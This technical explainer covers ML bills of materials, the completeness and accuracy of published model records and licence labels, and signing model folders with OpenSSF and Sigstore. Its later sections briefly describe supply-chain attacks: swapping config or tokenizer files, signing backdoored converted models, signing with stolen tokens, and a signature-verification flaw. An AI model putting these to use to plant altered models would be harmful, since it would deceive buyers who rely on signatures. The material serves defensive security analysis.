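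An entry can be badly wrong and still follow every rule of the format, so software that checks only the format will accept it. A signature over the file will not reveal the mistake either. The CycloneDX guide, for example, gives the model Qwen-7B a score of 58.2 on the MMLU knowledge test, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. Somebody apparently centred the interval on the 95% confidence level instead of on the score, which lies far outside it. For a test of about 14,000 questions, the interval should run from roughly 57.4 to 59.0. The guide's energy example, for an openly fake model, pairs 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity from natural gas with 31.22 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is more than 100,000 times too much.

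### Required fields and missing ones

The smallest valid ML-BOM in CycloneDX contains almost nothing:

```
{ "bomFormat": "CycloneDX", "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": { "component": {
    "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "pedestrian-detector" } } }
```

CycloneDX requires each file to state the format's name and version, and to give a type and a name for each component. It recommends a model card (the standards term is "SHOULD") but does not require one.

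SPDX requires somewhat more. Rajbahadur and colleagues count five required fields in the AI profile and six in the Dataset profile, mostly basic details such as a version or a download location. SPDX's *AI* also requires exactly one declared licence and one concluded licence for every AI package, though the working group's minimal example has neither. Hyperparameters, the description of training and energy use are all optional, so a buyer who asks only for "a valid SPDX file" may learn nothing about how the supplier trained the model. The contract should list the fields the buyer wants.

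Much of the remaining content is free text. In SPDX, this includes descriptions of training, limitations, known biases and data collection. CycloneDX uses free text for limitations, trade-offs and ethical considerations. A human assessor can learn a lot from a well-written paragraph, but software can check little beyond whether the field is empty.

Some items from a full training record have no standard place in either format. If the supplier ships the checkpoint from pass 24, neither format has a field for how it chose that checkpoint. If an engineer halves the learning rate at pass 20, the hyperparameter list has no standard way to show when the value changed or why. The supplier can attach the annotators' instructions as a document, but no field marks them as labelling instructions. A bill of materials also describes the released model, so the nineteen other detectors trained with different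 seeds do not belong in it. The supplier can put most of these items in comments or custom properties, but a reader would have to search for them there.

### How the SPDX working group chose its fields

The short list of required fields was deliberate. The SPDX community formed a working group on AI in 2021, and by May 2024 the group had held 82 weekly meetings with 92 participants, 20 of whom attended more than six. Participants included researchers, developers, product managers and lawyers. The group considered 103 candidate fields. To be included, a field had to serve the purpose of the bill of materials, have a workable representation and have the group's consensus. Rajbahadur and colleagues, several of whom took part, give the final number as 36, although their counts for the two profiles, 20 and 18, add up to 38.

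They describe the work as action research, a method in which researchers try to change a practice while they study it, though they acknowledge that they applied the label afterwards. Researchers using this method diagnose a problem, plan a response, carry it out, observe the results, reflect on them and repeat the cycle. The group drafted fields, presented them at conferences and to other working groups, published two release candidates and revised the draft after each round. Members and outsiders proposed 20 changes to the AI and dataset parts, and the group accepted 16. The paper is an insiders' account of how the group worked, with no comparison group to show whether the cycles led to a better standard.

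The main disagreement was about how much information to ask for. Early drafts tried to cover every detail of an AI system, and practitioners objected that most organisations don't keep such information. Some of it may not exist in accessible form. Even the well-known image datasets ImageNet and CIFAR-10 do not fully disclose their sources. Size was another worry, since a comprehensive bill of materials for a self-driving car could reach several gigabytes. The group decided to put adoption ahead of completeness. For example, it created one field for biases already documented instead of trying to list every possible form of bias.

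At a conference in Japan in 2022, participants argued that tracking the history of models and data separately would make the format too hard to adopt. The group merged the two into a single field about data collection. This shortened the form, but software cannot trace the supplier's entry in that field, a sentence about dashboard cameras, back to the raw frames.

For energy use and test results, however, the group moved from plain text to structured values. An early draft, *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, records energy consumption as plain text, and the group changed this after someone at a panel in Vancouver asked how anyone would search such fields. The group also added a field, requested by a separate working group on licence compliance, that lists the standards a model or dataset already meets. It postponed fields for configuration and deployment to version 3.1 because they were harder to capture.

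Rajbahadur and colleagues then checked whether the fields covered what people needed. They found a place for everything their ten interviewees had asked for except configuration and deployment, and a large software company found a place for every item in its internal ethics and legal checklists. These results are weaker evidence of coverage than they appear, because a general text field can hold almost any item. The authors concede that the good match with medical device rules depends partly on free-text summaries. In their table, they also count the match between hardware and camera sensors as coverage.

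### Model cards, datasheets and experiment logs

People often use "model card" and "ML-BOM" interchangeably, and CycloneDX adds to the confusion by putting a model card object inside its ML-BOM. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents for people deciding whether to use a model. A model card describes what the model is for, how well it performs under different conditions and where it is likely to fail. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which are similar documents for datasets, in 2018. The dataset's creators answer a fixed set of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and who maintains it.

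An experiment log, such as one kept in MLflow, is a team's working record of its runs, including failed ones. A machine learning bill of materials (ML-BOM) lists the parts of a released model and identifies them precisely enough for software to match them against other lists.

These documents serve different purposes. The van maker would check the model card to see whether the supplier meant the detector for use after dark, and the datasheet to see how the supplier chose the street images. If the detector behaved oddly, the supplier's engineers would check the experiment log to see whether training had gone wrong at adjustment 31,000. If somebody reported a malicious release of an image library, the van maker would search the ML-BOMs of all its models for that release.

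SPDX bills of materials and model cards share much of their content. At the software company in Rajbahadur and colleagues' study, SPDX fields could supply 60% of the entries in existing model cards. Conversely, for models from outside the company, web scraping and services such as Hugging Face's could fill 40% of the SPDX fields. JFrog's product also collects what it can from the model's source, then lets authorized users edit some fields.

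Automatic collection saves work, but an entry copied from a model card is still a declared field. If the card gives the wrong dataset version, the ML-BOM will too. According to CycloneDX, version 1.7 partly addresses this with citations, which identify the person, organisation or tool that supplied an entry and when. The van maker could then see that an entry came from a model card. How often published records are complete or correct has to be measured separately.

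### Licences and known vulnerabilities

A trained model can depend on several licences, because the base model, the training code and each dataset may have their own. An ML-BOM connects these parts, so software can collect the licences and flag problems such as a commercial detector trained on a dataset licensed only for non-commercial use. Bennet describes a demonstration tool that compares information from several sources and reports conflicting licences.

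SPDX separates the declared licence, which the publisher states, from the concluded licence, which whoever writes the bill of materials believes applies after investigating. If the base model's web page declares a permissive licence but the supplier finds a file in the repository with stricter terms, the supplier can record both, and the van maker's lawyers can see the conflict. The lawyers still have to decide the legal question of whether a dataset's terms bind a model trained on it.

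For security flaws, an ML-BOM helps most with the software around the model. The public CVE list gives each known flaw an identifier, and security databases link that identifier to the affected products and versions. A program can compare those products and versions with the components in a bill of materials. When it finds a match, the supplier can use CycloneDX to tell customers whether attackers can exploit the flaw in the finished product.

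Training complicates this last judgement. The flawed library may have run only on the supplier's machines, so attackers can't exploit it in the van itself. But an intruder might still have used it during training to change the weights, and the van would then run the altered model. The supplier therefore needs to consider the training machines as well as the product before telling customers they are unaffected.

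No comparable public database exists to match datasets against. A supplier could attach a vulnerability entry to the street-scenes component in CycloneDX, but it would have to find and describe the problem on its own.

One reason is that people rarely agree on what counts as a flaw in a dataset, whereas a bug that lets an attacker run code is a flaw in almost any program. A shortage of night images in a street-scene dataset is a serious problem for vans that deliver after dark, but not for vans that stop at sunset. A database could record the shortage, but whether to mark the dataset as "affected" would depend on how it is used.

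Datasets are also harder to identify than software libraries. A library usually has numbered releases in a public index, and everyone who installs the same release gets the same files. Developers filter datasets, resize their images and mix in private data, often without giving the result a new public name. Some datasets, including LAION-5B, are lists of links to images, so people who download them in different years may get different images.

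Models are also harder to repair than software. A developer can usually fix a flawed library by installing a newer version and rebuilding the program. Deleting a bad image from street-scenes does not change the weights of the existing detector, so the supplier has to retrain it to remove the image's influence. The supplier often cannot tell beforehand whether that influence was large enough to matter.

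If investigators publish the digests of illegal or poisoned images, a supplier can compare them with the digests of its own files, provided it kept a list for every version of the dataset. Even with a full list, the supplier will miss an image that somebody resized before training.

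## How complete and accurate published records are

CycloneDX and SPDX make most training fields optional, so the value of a published record depends on how much its publisher chose to enter. Researchers can easily measure completeness with a program that counts the filled fields in thousands of files. Accuracy is much harder to measure, because someone has to compare each entry with an independent account of the training run, and most public models have no such account. Most studies therefore measure completeness, and the training details they count are mostly declared by the publisher.

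### What publishers fill in

Publishers on Hugging Face can use structured tags at the top of a model card to name the licence, base model and training datasets. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 7.1% of models on the site declare their training datasets this way. Many of the others may have no users. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.92 million models in August 2025, fewer than 8% of which had received a "like".

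Publishers of more popular models publish better records. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an OWASP generator on the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The generator reads a model's page, writes an ML-BOM in CycloneDX format and scores it out of 100 for the share of expected fields it could fill. In *ALOHA*, D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025) built a similar generator of the same name and tested it on a random sample of 312 of the 1,643 models with at least 100 downloads and 100 likes.

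| Field | Erfan and colleagues, 97,940 models | D'Avino and colleagues, 312 models |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 73% | 91% |
| Datasets | 39% | 28% |
| Hyperparameters | 25% | not counted |
| Description | 99.99% (0.2% meaningful) | 43% |
| Intended use | 0% | 25% |
| Test results | 0% | 13% |
| Energy or environmental impact | 0.02% | 0.6% |

The mean score in the larger study was 54.3, but this overstates how much the publishers had documented. The lowest score for any model was 46.6, partly because each file earns 20 points for required entries, such as the format's name, that the generator fills in automatically. Nearly every file had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 contained anything beyond placeholder text.

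The zeros in the middle column are probably due more to the generator missing information than to publishers omitting it. ALOHA found an intended use for a quarter of its models, and 699 of the 10,000 most downloaded model cards have a section headed "Uses", so some pages do contain this information. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in the generator's extraction may affect which fields appear.

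D'Avino and colleagues checked all 1,470 missing entries in their sample by hand to find out why they were missing. In 78% of cases, the model card did not contain the information. In another 22%, the publisher had put it in a section where ALOHA did not look, for example under a custom heading. Better software could therefore recover about a fifth of the missing entries from the cards, but the rest would have to come from other documents or from the publisher.

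The documents that model cards refer to contain a good deal of information missing from the cards themselves. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) looked for evidence on 20 topics, including licensing, privacy, energy use and the pay of data workers, in the documentation of 26 models that can write code. A language model answered five yes-or-no questions about each document and topic and had to quote a supporting passage for every "yes". The average score was 1.77 out of 5 for the model cards alone, and 2.82 when the papers, dataset pages and other documents they referred to were included. For one of the OLMo 2 models, the OWASP generator identified the technical paper but reported energy use as missing, although the paper gives 131 megawatt-hours for pretraining.

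Following references can attach evidence to the wrong model or version, as Xu and colleagues found. Publishers often write one paper for a whole family of models. If the pedestrian detector's supplier links to a paper about version 1 from the page for version 2, a generator that reads the paper will fill in more fields for version 2, but some will be false.

### Licence labels as a test of accuracy

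Licences are one of the few declared fields that outsiders can check at scale, by comparing a label with the repository's files or with the terms of the material used. The Data Provenance Initiative, a project that audits AI training data, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources. According to Xu and colleagues, the auditors found that hosting platforms omitted the licence in over 70% of cases. Some existing labels were more permissive than the datasets' creators had intended.

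Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 allow almost any use of a work, provided that anyone who redistributes it includes the licence text and copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing*, Jewitt and colleagues checked whether repositories labelled as permissive included both. The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of 1,015 datasets and 95.8% of 4,077 models. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications that used the models. The label may still be correct when the text is missing, but a buyer then has only the label to rely on.

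*Don't Trust the Label* traced licences along 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset to a model to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Restrictive terms seldom reached the application. When the dataset had a share-alike licence, which requires people to share derived works on the same terms, the application also had one in only 4.7% of cases. The text model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 1,656 applications use, is labelled Apache-2.0, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no declared licence and three have share-alike licences. The study compares labels without determining what the law requires, and it covers only models whose publishers declare their datasets.

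A label can also be false. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT licence although the rights holders had not agreed to it. A completeness score would still have counted the licence field as filled.

### What a generator cannot see

When a user enters a model's name, ALOHA fetches the model's tags and the text of its card from Hugging Face and copies each item into the matching CycloneDX field. If the tags name any datasets, it also fetches their descriptions and adds them as components. It never has access to the training run.

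Suppose the pedestrian detector's supplier also trained on 20,000 images copied from a competitor and did not mention them. The model card names only street-scenes 3.2. An honest supplier who had used only that dataset would publish the same card, so ALOHA would produce the same ML-BOM in both cases, however well it read the card.

For the same reason, ALOHA cannot detect a substituted base model. If the supplier fine-tuned a different detector from the one it names, ALOHA copies the name from the tag and does not compare the weights with those of the supposed parent. Vandendriessche and colleagues raise this objection and add that ALOHA cannot detect unreported preprocessing. To test the claimed parentage, an investigator would have to compare the two models' weights or outputs separately.

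A generator can compute some details directly from the weights file, such as its digest and size. An ML-BOM written after training may therefore identify the weights file reliably but give an unverified account of its history. When researchers proposed an ALOHA-generated file to a model's owners on Hugging Face, they wrote that it "matches the current model information". ALOHA built the file from that information, so the match is not evidence that the information is correct.

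*AIGen* (2026) describes a tool for companies that keep their own training records. The tool takes some entries directly from MLflow and uses a language model to write others from unstructured documents. The MLflow entries may be observed fields, but those written by the language model are at best summaries of what people declared, so readers need the tool to label each entry's source.

### Different generators, different lists

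SBOM generators also produce inconsistent records for ordinary software, where the components are files that a program can inspect. Radanliev and colleagues cite research in which these tools often gave different results for the same software, depending on how they read files and worked out indirect dependencies.

The pedestrian detector's training software shows how this could happen. One generator might read the supplier's handwritten list of 12 requirements and report 12 packages. Another might read the lock file and report 90, including indirect dependencies. A third might scan the whole container image and report 400, including system libraries that nobody on the team chose. Each list could be accurate for the source it came from, but a reader who treated the list of 12 as everything that ran would be wrong.

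Agreement between two generators is weak evidence of accuracy, because both may read the same incomplete file. To measure accuracy, researchers need software whose contents they already know. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes collections of such software as fundamental for evaluating generators, and one of its examples covers 46 Java projects. A comparable collection for trained models would need training runs observed from start to finish.

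### An evaluation of automatic capture

Software that records a run while it happens avoids some of these problems. Radanliev and colleagues tested their own capture software in a simulated trusted research environment, a secure facility where approved researchers can analyse sensitive data such as health records. They used a cancer outcome model built with XGBoost, a library that combines many small decision trees, and planned to run it under three conditions: people logging dependencies by hand, an ordinary SBOM generator, and their automated ML-BOM system. They report three main results, each narrower than its name suggests.

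| Result | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity" | rebuilt the recorded software in four isolated environments and compared the components' digests |
| 96.2% precision in matching vulnerabilities | compared the system's matches with two existing scanners across 17 workflows |
| 63% less manual oversight | compared analysts' average time per validation cycle: 110 minutes before, 41 after |

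The 98.7% figure concerns the software environment, not how often retraining gave the same model. The differences came from operating system libraries that the system downloaded during the rebuild and that were missing from the original record. The 17 workflows contained 6,520 components, or about 380 each, so a 1.3% mismatch is about five components per workflow. In a further test, the container images were bit-for-bit identical at three of four sites, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

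The system reported 181 different vulnerabilities across the workflows. Its recall, the share of real matches it found, was 91.4%, which was lower than its precision, the share of reported matches that were correct. If both rates apply to that set, about 7 reports were wrong and the system missed about 16 other vulnerabilities. The misses came mainly from undocumented dependencies and unclear version numbers in older containers. The comparison also cannot reveal a flaw that all the tools overlooked.

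The time saving is the hardest result to interpret, because the paper does not report how many analysts took part or how many cycles they timed. It also gives no separate results for the three conditions, so readers cannot make the design's most useful comparison, between the automated ML-BOM and an ordinary SBOM.

A test of this size can show that the approach is feasible, but it cannot establish an error rate for other organisations or for large neural networks trained on many GPUs. The software captured most of an environment well enough for somebody to rebuild it elsewhere, at least for the workloads the developers chose. The authors present the results as evidence of portability and leave observation of independent organisations to future work. The test also provides little evidence about training data. If a researcher had entered the wrong cancer registry as the data source, none of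 the three percentages would have changed.

### Awareness, cost and upkeep

Stalnaker and colleagues conducted the best-known survey on bills of materials. They questioned 138 professionals, including experienced SBOM users, AI specialists and lawyers, and interviewed eight of them. Vandendriessche and colleagues report that only about half of the respondents were familiar with SBOMs, and D'Avino and colleagues report that almost none knew of a tool for producing ML-BOMs. The finding about tools is probably out of date because the survey predates ALOHA and the OWASP generator. Some respondents were chosen for their SBOM experience, so awareness among developers in general may have been lower.

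The expense of keeping records is mostly labour, and it recurs because the record has to change whenever the software or model does. If a supplier retrained five models every week and checked each new record, this would take about 477 hours a year with the old procedure and 178 with the automated one, assuming the times from the research environment carried over. A supplier that cannot spare those hours may keep using the first record after the model has changed, so that the record is complete but wrong.

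Few companies have had a strong reason to pay for this work. ISACA's *Are AI BOMs the Future?* observed that organisations outside regulated fields such as medical devices often had no SBOMs in their security programmes. Allan Friedman, a former CISA official and leading SBOM advocate, argues in a paper discussed by CyberScoop that demand begins with a requirement to know what is in a product. The requirement could come from an industry rule, a contract or the law.

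### When an incomplete inventory still helps

Supporters of bills of materials argue that an inventory does not have to be complete to be useful. Their usual example is Log4j, a free logging library used in a great many Java products. When researchers disclosed a serious flaw in it in December 2021, many companies did not know whether they were using it. In Delinea's *The Importance of Software Bill of Materials SBOM with Allan Friedman*, Friedman says that knowing what you have makes the response much more efficient. Tech Transforms' *Episode 74* quotes an estimate that one organisation would save thousands of hours a year, but this is a prediction rather than a measurement.

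The argument is sound for components that the inventory lists. Suppose the van maker holds ML-BOMs for 40 models when somebody reports a malicious release of an image library. Twelve files list that release, eighteen list only other releases, and ten list no software at all. Engineers can start on the twelve within minutes and write to the suppliers of the ten. They can rule out the eighteen only if those lists are complete, since a container image may contain a second, unlisted copy of the library. Friedman recommends marking "known unknowns", and if suppliers did so, the engineers would know which of the eighteen to check again.

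This works only if the defect has a name or digest that matches an entry. Speakers in RedMonk's *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026), a discussion sponsored by a supply chain security company, mention 360,000 Java packages in Maven that contain undisclosed vulnerable code. A search for the name of a known vulnerable package would not find them. Trent (2026), in *SBOMs Under Pressure*, similarly objects that AI coding assistants add code and dependencies that never reach the SBOM, and concludes that an incomplete inventory will not protect its owner.

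Even a short list of datasets could be valuable because a few datasets account for most of the problems. Jewitt and colleagues found that 10% of the datasets without a declared licence accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model trained on such a dataset had a definite licence of its own. ImageNet-1K alone led to 243 models and 1,709 applications. If every publisher recorded only whether it had used any of the fifty most popular datasets, a rights holder or safety investigator could trace a large share of the affected models.

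The gaps in declared fields are unlikely to be random. A model publisher that trained on pirated books has more reason to omit the dataset than one that trained on Wikipedia, so the missing entries may be the ones an investigator most needs. An incomplete list is also poor evidence that something was absent. The van maker can use it to show that a test image was in the training data, but needs a complete list to show that no test images were.

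## Signing a model

A complete and accurate training record is of little use to the van maker if somebody can replace the model it describes without being noticed. A digital signature would reveal the swap, but signing tools for ordinary software usually handle one file at a time, and a released model is a folder of files. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a format for signing the whole folder. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

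### From a folder to a signature

Suppose the supplier delivers the pedestrian detector as three files. The file detector.safetensors holds the weights, and labels.txt lists the kinds of object the detector can report. The settings for using the model are in config.json, including the confidence threshold of 0.4 above which it reports a pedestrian.

The signing program creates a manifest that lists each file with its digest, normally from SHA-256, much as DVC does for a folder of images. It arranges the manifest in a fixed layout, so that the same entries always produce the same bytes, and signs those bytes with the supplier's private key. The program stores this "detached" signature in a separate file and leaves the model's files unchanged, so the method works for any model format.

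The signature file has several layers, shown here with invented digests cut to six characters.

```
model.sig (Sigstore bundle)
├── data for checking the signature: public key or certificate, log entry
└── envelope
    ├── statement (the manifest)
    │   ├── config.json            5e08b1
    │   ├── detector.safetensors   c41d7e
    │   └── labels.txt             a9f230
    └── signature over the statement
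```

The statement follows in-toto, a standard layout for signed statements about software. The outer layer comes from Sigstore, an open-source signing project, and existing Sigstore tools can read it.

To verify the model, the van maker's software checks the signature on the statement, computes new digests of the files it received and compares them with the digests in the statement. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with an IBM language model. Verification succeeded after signing and failed once the tester deleted config.json. The error message, "Signature mismatch", is a little misleading because the signature was intact and only the files had changed.

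In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that writes security guidance, recommends checking a model after download and ideally again just before loading it into memory. The advice is for models in general, and it matters for the vans because a check at headquarters does not cover a file that somebody replaces in the vehicle a month later.

### Why large models need a manifest

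Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into files of around 20 GB, according to Red Hat, so a one-terabyte model would have about fifty weights files. If its publisher signed each file separately, somebody could combine the weights from a June release with the configuration file from a January release, and every signature would be valid even though nobody had tested that combination.

The publisher could instead pack everything into one terabyte-sized file and sign that. Changing one line of the configuration would then mean hashing the whole file again, and a user who needed only part of the model would have to download all of it to check the signature.

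A manifest lists a separate digest for each file, and one signature covers the whole set. A user who needs only one of several formats in the folder can check just those files. Computers can also hash the files in parallel. At one gigabyte per second per processor, hashing a terabyte takes nearly 17 minutes on one processor and less than two on ten, if the storage can supply the data fast enough. For very large files, CoSAI suggests hashing portions of each file separately. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) still describes hashing on ordinary processors as impractical for companies that want to check their largest models at every stage, and proposes using GPUs instead.

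### Connecting a key to a name

A valid signature shows that the signer held the private key matching a particular public key. The van maker still has to find out whose key that is. It cannot rely on the bundle for this, because an impostor could sign a different detector and put the matching public key in the bundle. The software described in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) therefore requires users to specify whose signature they will accept.

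| Method | Who connects the key to a name | What the van maker needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | nobody | the supplier's public key, from a trusted source |
| Self-signed certificate | the supplier itself | that certificate, from a trusted source |
| Certificate from an authority | a public or company certificate authority | the authority's root certificate and the supplier's exact name |
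| Sigstore | a login provider and Sigstore's certificate authority | the supplier's login identity, the provider's name, and Sigstore's own public keys |

A bare key suits two companies that already deal with each other. The supplier could hand over its public key when they sign the contract. However, a bare key has no expiry date, and if a thief copies the private key, the supplier has to warn every customer individually.

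A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party until a certain date. With a certificate authority, the van maker can check many suppliers after obtaining one root certificate. It must also check the name on each certificate, because otherwise it would accept a "pedestrian detector" signed by any other customer of that authority. The certificate also doesn't show that the private key is hard to guess. Schneier (2026) reports in *Compromised TLS Certificates* that the Indian authority eMudhra had eight website certificates with private keys of 3 to 8 bits. An attacker could find any of these keys in at most 256 guesses, whereas a normal-sized key of that type has about 2³⁸⁴ possible values.

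With Sigstore, a supplier does not have to guard a private key for years. The engineer logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues a short-lived login token. The signing software creates a new pair of keys and sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority returns a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the key to the engineer's login identity. The software signs the manifest, records the signing in Sigstore's transparency log and discards the private key. An automated training program can do the same under its own identity.

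The van maker will usually verify the model long after the ten-minute certificate has expired, so it needs evidence that the supplier signed while the certificate was valid. The log entry or a separate timestamping service can provide this. The van maker also needs to know which login identity to expect, preferably from the contract rather than the download page, because an impostor could have made that page.

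A transparency log is a public list to which people can only add entries. Sigstore's log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which links them all to a single top digest. With a billion entries, about 30 digests are enough to prove that the log contains a particular signature, and the bundle includes this proof. If the log's operator altered an old entry, the top digest would no longer be consistent with earlier ones that other people had saved. A supplier can discover misuse of its identity by searching the log for entries under its own name, although the log does not prevent the misuse. Sigstore therefore advises signers to monitor the log.

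A flaw made public on 3 December 2026 shows how much depends on the ten-minute limit. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains that an attacker with one stolen login token could have gone on signing new files indefinitely. The problem involved Ed25519, a common signature method in which the verifier checks the equation

S·B = R + k·A

A signature is valid if S·B = R + k·A, where R and S make up the signature, B is a fixed point on a curve, A is the signer's public key, and k is a number computed from R, A and the message. Sigstore accepted the point that acts as zero in this arithmetic as a public key. With that key, k·A is zero, so the check no longer depends on the message and one fixed signature is valid for every message. Sigstore's timestamps cover the signature, so a timestamp obtained during the certificate's ten minutes of validity would also work for any file created later. Chainguard,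 a software security company, reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day.

### Four events at the pedestrian detector's supplier

In the table below, the van maker knows which signer to expect and rejects unsigned models.

| Event | Signature over the weights only | Signature over the whole folder |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody changes the weights file | detects it | detects it |
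| Somebody swaps config.json | misses it | detects it |
| A thief signs an altered model with the supplier's identity | misses it | misses it |
| The supplier trains on the wrong dataset and signs the result | misses it | misses it |

If an intruder changes the weights file, its digest no longer matches the signed digest, c41d7e, and verification fails. The intruder could also replace model.sig, but unless they can sign as the supplier, the new signature would carry the wrong name. Deleting the signature would fool any buyer who accepts unsigned models.

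Verification also fails after a harmless change, such as the van maker's conversion of the weights to a lower precision. The van maker can sign the converted file under its own name, but the signature doesn't show that the engineer converted it correctly. The same problem affects the converted language models that many people run on their own computers. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such models. None recorded enough about the conversion software and its build for an outsider to repeat the conversion from the record and expect identical bytes. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest converter can put a valid signature on a backdoored file. The obstacle is mostly missing information. In four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, they reproduced seven of eight converted files exactly after working out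 two undisclosed settings.

Suppose somebody swaps the detector's configuration file for one that raises the confidence threshold from 0.4 to 0.9. The weights are unchanged, but the detector now ignores every pedestrian it is less than 90% sure about. In a language model, the equivalent target might be the tokenizer, the file that determines how text becomes numbers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that relies on such files because publishers often sign only the weights. Signing and checking the entire release would block the attack, but the study found that publishers on open model hubs rarely do so. Even with a full manifest, the van maker should check which paths its verification command ignores, because files in those paths are unprotected.

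A signature made with a stolen signing identity passes every test the van maker's software can apply. According to Vectra AI's *Shai-Hulud Part 2*, a self-spreading program attacked TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, this way in 2026. It took a login token from the memory of the project's build machine, used the token to obtain a genuine Sigstore certificate, and signed a malicious package. Signatures applied by a package index have the same weakness. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) notes that a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same index signature as a real one.

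The supplier can compare Sigstore's log with its own list of releases and warn the van maker if it finds a signature that none of its staff made. A thief who copied a bare private key could sign in secret, because that method leaves no log entry. Either way, the van maker would accept the altered detector until the supplier warned it. To make the theft less useful, the supplier could require a second person to approve each model release, as VentureBeat recommends for widely used packages.

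An engineer leaves an old path in the training configuration, so the program reads street-scenes 3.1, which has no night images, instead of version 3.2. The supplier signs the detector in good faith, and every check succeeds. The format allows the supplier to include the dataset in the signed folder, but if the supplier included version 3.2, all the digests would match despite the mistake. A manifest lists files that belong together but does not record whether one of them was used to produce another.

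### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes a "Signed" badge on the catalogue pages and shows how to verify DashCamNet, a model for dashboard cameras. The current documentation, *Model Signature Verification*, still applies the policy to all models in the catalogue. NVIDIA now also uses the format to sign agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents (*Verify Signed Agent Skills*).

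One of the documentation's examples is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature on the model shows that NVIDIA published those files, but it is not evidence from Meta. Users download the certificate for checking signatures from the same catalogue service as the model, so a careful buyer would confirm the certificate once through another channel, then save it and use that copy for later checks.

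Adoption elsewhere is more tentative. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) names Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, as a hub that has integrated the format, but later describes the work as an experiment and a prototype. In that design, the hub automatically signs each model during upload, under the identity of the uploader's account. IBM signs models in its Granite family through Sigstore and calls the feature experimental. To verify one, a user has to enter a specific IBM email address and the address of IBM's login service.

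Checking model signatures has advanced less than signing models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that companies still had to arrange verification by hand when their servers downloaded a model, although Red Hat ships a tool that can check a model's signature before the program using it starts. Verification is also incomplete for ordinary software, even though developers have had much longer to solve the problem. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) tested 25 popular package managers and found that only two verified the integrity of everything they downloaded.

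### Adding the training history

Google's security team acknowledged that a Sigstore signature "cannot answer every question" users have about a model (Google, 2023). Sharif similarly notes in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that signatures on model files do not cover where the training data came from. OpenSSF and CoSAI plan to add some of the missing information to the signed statement, including training data sources, the hardware used, the model version and compliance details. In version 1.1.1 of the signing software, from October 2025, signed model card information was still a future feature.

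CoSAI distinguishes claims about a model's digest, claims about the process and inputs that produced it, and claims about its properties, such as a test score. Each claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A". The buyer decides whether to trust that party, checks the signature and relies on what the party states. If the statement later proves false, the buyer can stop trusting the signer, which gives a supplier with a reputation to protect a reason to be honest. However, a van maker may not learn about the missing night images until after an accident.

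CoSAI also overstates what suppliers gain when it writes that signing makes them "immune to claims of negligence or liability". If a supplier signed a defective detector, the signature would make it harder for the supplier to deny having issued the detector.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) developed a standard for attaching signed histories to photographs and videos, and its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends this to models and datasets. A model's signed record, or Content Credential, lists its "ingredients" with their locations and digests. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, so the detector's credential would list the public object detector 2.0 and street-scenes 3.2. This explicitly records that the detector was derived from them, which a manifest that only lists the files together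 does not do.

For a dataset, the credential can list every file with its digest and keep the training, test and evaluation parts separate. An auditor can then look for overlap between these parts, or for signs that somebody picked easy test images. C2PA also recommends treating each intermediate checkpoint as a separate model, with the previous checkpoint and the dataset as ingredients. If the supplier shipped the checkpoint from pass 24, the van maker could trace it back through the earlier checkpoints. The guidance leaves most of the remaining training details, including hyperparameters and the security of the training environment, to future versions.

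Some of C2PA's wording is too optimistic. It suggests that a model trained on data and software protected by its credentials can make "secure predictions" if nobody tampers with the model afterwards, but images that an annotator mislabelled before signing would also have valid credentials.

All these schemes depend on what the signer could know. A valid signature from the expected party supports two of the four claims behind "verified provenance". It supports identity because the files match the signed digests, and origin because that party issued them. It supports a process claim only if the signed statement describes the process and the signer knew what had happened. A hub that signs during upload knows which account sent the files but nothing about the training. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature would not reveal a change made between training and signing. *Launch of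 Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing during training instead, which closes this gap.

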